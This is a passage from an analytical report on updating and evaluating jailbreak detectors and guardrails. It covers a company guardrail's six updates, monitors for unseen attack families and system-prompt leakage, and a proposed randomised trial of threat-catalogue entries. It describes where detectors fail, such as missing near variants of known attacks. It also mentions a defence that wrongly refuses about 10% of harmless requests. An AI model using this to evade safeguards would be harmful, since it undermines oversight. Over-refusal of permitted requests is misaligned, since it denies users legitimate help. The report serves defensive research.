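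The weekly updates needed no new human labels. The detector labelled each week's prompts and then trained on its own labels, which worked as well as using correct labels because the attacks changed slowly. But when the researchers trained the first version on one week of data instead of a month, and allowed it to flag 1% of ordinary requests, the self-updating detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for the version that never changed. Updating a detector with bad labels can therefore make it slightly worse than leaving it alone.

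Detectors also need more than one update. *DRIFT* (2026) examines detectors for web addresses that malicious software generates automatically, a much older problem in computer security. It reports that detectors trained on recent data began with low error rates but got worse quickly within a year or two.

### Six updates at a working company

The most useful recent evidence comes from a deployed guardrail sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. A guardrail is a separate model that screens what users send to an AI system and what the system replies. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows this one through six updates, each in response to a threat it had let through or handled badly. Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques, and three were kinds of harmful content that the guardrail had not been trained to recognise.

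For each update, staff confirmed the new threat and supplied at least 30 examples. AI agents wrote about 4,000 more, half of them harmless, and retrained the guardrail on a selection of these and the earlier examples. The researchers tested every version on all six threats, using examples kept out of the training. The table shows the F1 score, which combines recall and precision and reaches 100 only when both are perfect.

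| Threat, in order of update | At the start | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak technique A | 73 | 73 | 97 | 96 |
| False claims about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61 | 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Jailbreak technique B | 84 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| Jailbreak technique C | 58 | 69 | 97 | 97 |

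The middle columns separate the effect of a threat's own update from the effect of updates aimed at other threats. Detection of each of the last five threats had already improved before its own update arrived, by about 7 points on average. Its own update then added about 36 points. Learning about known threats helped with unknown ones, but much less than learning about the threat itself.

An outdated detector can also fail by blocking too much. The original guardrail caught 97% of harmful requests that used technique B, but it also blocked 67% of harmless requests written in the same style. After the update for that technique, it caught 98% of the harmful requests and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones. Measuring only how many attacks the guardrail caught would have shown almost no benefit from the new entry. For gambling, the original guardrail instead missed too many harmful requests,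 catching only 43%, while the updated one caught 99%.

Ming and colleagues also tried a rival system that adapts when it notices unusual inputs. It never adapted to the two kinds of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary. The anomaly detector in Project Hertha had a similar problem, as it could not tell unusual criminal behaviour from unusual innocent behaviour. Harmful behaviour can be unusual or ordinary, so looking for unusual behaviour is a poor substitute for knowing what the harm looks like.

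Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the company's older manual process. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. Staff had to take over the other one, an attack in a language for which the AI agents wrote poor examples.

Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, and they chose which six threats to present. Most of the test cases came from the company's customers. On a separate set of attacks reproduced from published research on technique C, the final update raised the score from 77 to 92, a smaller gain than the one from 69 to 97 on the company's own traffic. The guardrail's scores on six general safety tests stayed about the same throughout, so the updates did not obviously undo its earlier training. The study measures how well the guardrail classifies requests, not how much harm the updates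 prevented.

### Attack families that nobody had catalogued

The studies differ on how well a detector catches attacks from a family absent from its data. Piet and colleagues tested their detector, which they updated weekly, on two such families. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one family and 14% of the other, compared with 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the main test.

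They also built a monitor that doesn't rely on what a jailbreak looks like. When an AI model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it came with and tests whether the jailbreak also makes a model answer other harmful requests. This monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks in the two unseen families. It was weaker than the detector on familiar attacks, missing 4.1% of the effective ones while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary prompts. A company could use the detector for known attacks and the monitor to find candidates for new catalogue entries.

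*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports far better results on unseen families of attacks that try to make an AI model reveal its hidden standing instructions. The researchers trained a detector on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each family had been left out once. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks and flagged no harmless prompts.

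The narrow subject may explain much of the difference. All four families are attempts to extract the same kind of information, whereas jailbreaks can have almost any goal. The test was also easier than real use, because half the prompts were attacks. Each round had about 1,000 harmless prompts, and a detector that flags none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, that rate would produce about three false alarms for every attack.

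*AttentionSwitch* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about the value of cataloguing attack methods. It compares two versions of a defence, one trained on plain harmful requests and two families of jailbreak, and the other on the plain harmful requests alone. The first rejected 96.58% of attacks and the second 96.44%, so training on the known jailbreaks added almost nothing. Both versions wrongly refused roughly 10% of harmless requests on a test of over-refusal.

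This is good evidence that some defences can recognise a harmful request whatever its form. But the defence still had to learn which requests are harmful, so a catalogue of harms may stay useful to developers even if their defences no longer depend on a list of tricks. In Sangfor's case, half the gaps arose because the guardrail had never learned that gambling advice or certain false claims were a problem. It is less clear how well such a defence would hold up against someone who knew how it worked and designed an attack against it.

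### Noticing that nothing in the catalogue fits

Even if a detector can't stop a new attack, a catalogue may help a defender notice that the attack is new. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares a series of attack prompts with every known source of attacks. Each source is one attack method used against one AI model. The monitor raises an alarm if even the closest known source is a poor match for long enough.

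The researchers tested eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. They used only the known attacks to set thresholds intended to keep false alarms to about 1% or less. The version of the monitor that uses recent prompts detected the new source in 46% of cases, and the version that accumulates evidence over the whole series detected it in 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 series that came from a single known source.

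Attacks that closely resembled a known source were much harder to recognise as new. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between distance from the nearest known source and the detection rate was 0.98. This need not matter if existing defences also stop the similar attacks, but a small change to a familiar method could defeat a safeguard without being recognised as new.

Qian and colleagues also added the monitor to two existing guardrails. In series of prompts that switched from a known source to an unknown one, the guardrails alone blocked 40% and 30% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. The monitor raised those shares by 7 to 10 percentage points, but it also sent another 8% to 16% of the prompts in those series for stricter review. The calculation assumes that this review would stop every harmful answer. The monitor also starts from prompts already known to be attacks, which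 someone running a real service would first have to pick out from millions of innocent requests.

Another approach is to monitor changes in the overall mix of traffic. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), all ten campaigns that used unfamiliar attacks triggered an alarm, but typically only once the campaign made up about 11.5% of traffic. That might be soon enough when thousands of people copy a popular jailbreak, but it would not catch a romance scammer who accounts for one conversation in 100,000.

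After an alarm, people label some of the new traffic, and the same system prepares a revised detector. It accepts the revision only if, on examples held out of training, the revised detector catches nearly as many attacks as the old one did before the campaign and wrongly blocks few additional harmless requests. If the revision fails, people label more examples, up to a fixed limit. If it still fails at that limit, engineers have to retrain the underlying classifier. A bank could apply the same test before replacing a rule in response to a new typology.

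### A trial that would isolate the effect

None of these studies shows what happens when real defenders receive a catalogue entry that similar defenders do not have. A randomised trial could test this by releasing each new entry to randomly chosen defenders at staggered dates, so that all defenders eventually received every entry. The organisers would then compare how well defenders with and without each entry detected cases that were later confirmed.

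Suppose a financial intelligence unit sends a new entry on funnel accounts that use prepaid cards to half of the banks in January and to the other half in May. Between those dates, the police and victims identify criminal accounts at both groups of banks. For each account, the organisers check whether the bank had flagged it before anyone told the bank about it. If the early banks had flagged 40% and the late banks 30%, the entry would have raised detection by about 10 percentage points. A general rise in reporting, which makes Project Protect's figures so hard to interpret, would affect both groups equally because they operate over the same months.

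The late banks should also get a short notice in January that names the crime but gives no method or indicators. Otherwise the early banks might do better only because the entry reminded their staff to look for funnel accounts. To stop a bank from improving its results by flagging everyone, each bank should have a fixed number of alerts in proportion to its number of customers, as the models in Project Hertha did.

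The trial would need a separate measure for each claim about catalogues:

| Claim | What to measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders report more | Reports filed per 100,000 customers | Staff may relabel reports they would have filed anyway |
| Defenders detect more | Share of later confirmed cases already flagged, and share of alerts that were right | Defenders may confirm mainly the cases their entry describes |
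| Criminals and AI systems do less harm | Money lost or people hurt, across all defenders | Criminals may move from early defenders to late ones |

The confirmed cases have to come from people who do not rely on the entry, such as victims, police working on other leads, or staff at another company. If the organisers searched old records with the entry's own indicators, they would find the cases that the banks that received the entry early were best prepared to catch. The people who confirm cases should not know which banks had the entry.

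Displacement would be the main difficulty in measuring harm. If launderers moved from the early banks to the late ones, losses at the early banks would fall while the total stayed the same. The organisers could reduce this problem by releasing the entry to every bank in randomly chosen regions and to none elsewhere, though launderers who work nationally could still move between regions.

To distinguish reliably between detection rates of 30% and 40%, a trial of this kind would need about 350 confirmed cases in each group if the cases were independent. But cases at the same bank tend to have the same outcome, because the same software catches or misses them. With 12 cases per bank and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the trial would need about 550 cases from 46 banks in each group. That is feasible for a common fraud in a large country, but not for a rare crime.

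There are too few large AI developers to divide into two groups like this, but the organisers could randomise the entries instead. With six developers and 40 entries, each developer would receive a random 20 at the start and the other 20 three months later. Each developer would be compared with itself, so one with unusually good investigators would not distort the result.

This version would slightly understate the benefit if learning about the first 20 patterns also helped a developer detect the other 20, as happened to a small extent with Sangfor's guardrail. To measure that effect, the organisers would need some developers or smaller AI companies that received no new entries for the first three months. They could then compare how well both groups detected confirmed cases that matched none of the 40 entries. An editor who had not seen the detection results should decide which cases qualified,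 using written criteria for novelty.

Withholding a warning from some defenders is acceptable only if the delay is short and the entry is not urgent. A warning about an attack that is already causing serious damage should go to everyone immediately and stay out of the trial. For most other entries, a delay of a few months would not be unusual, since some of FinCEN's analyses have appeared two years or more after the events they cover. The staggered release also lets the organisers check their result by seeing whether the late group's detection rate catches up with the early group's once the late group has the entry and has had time to build detectors. If it does not, something other than the entry probably caused the gap.
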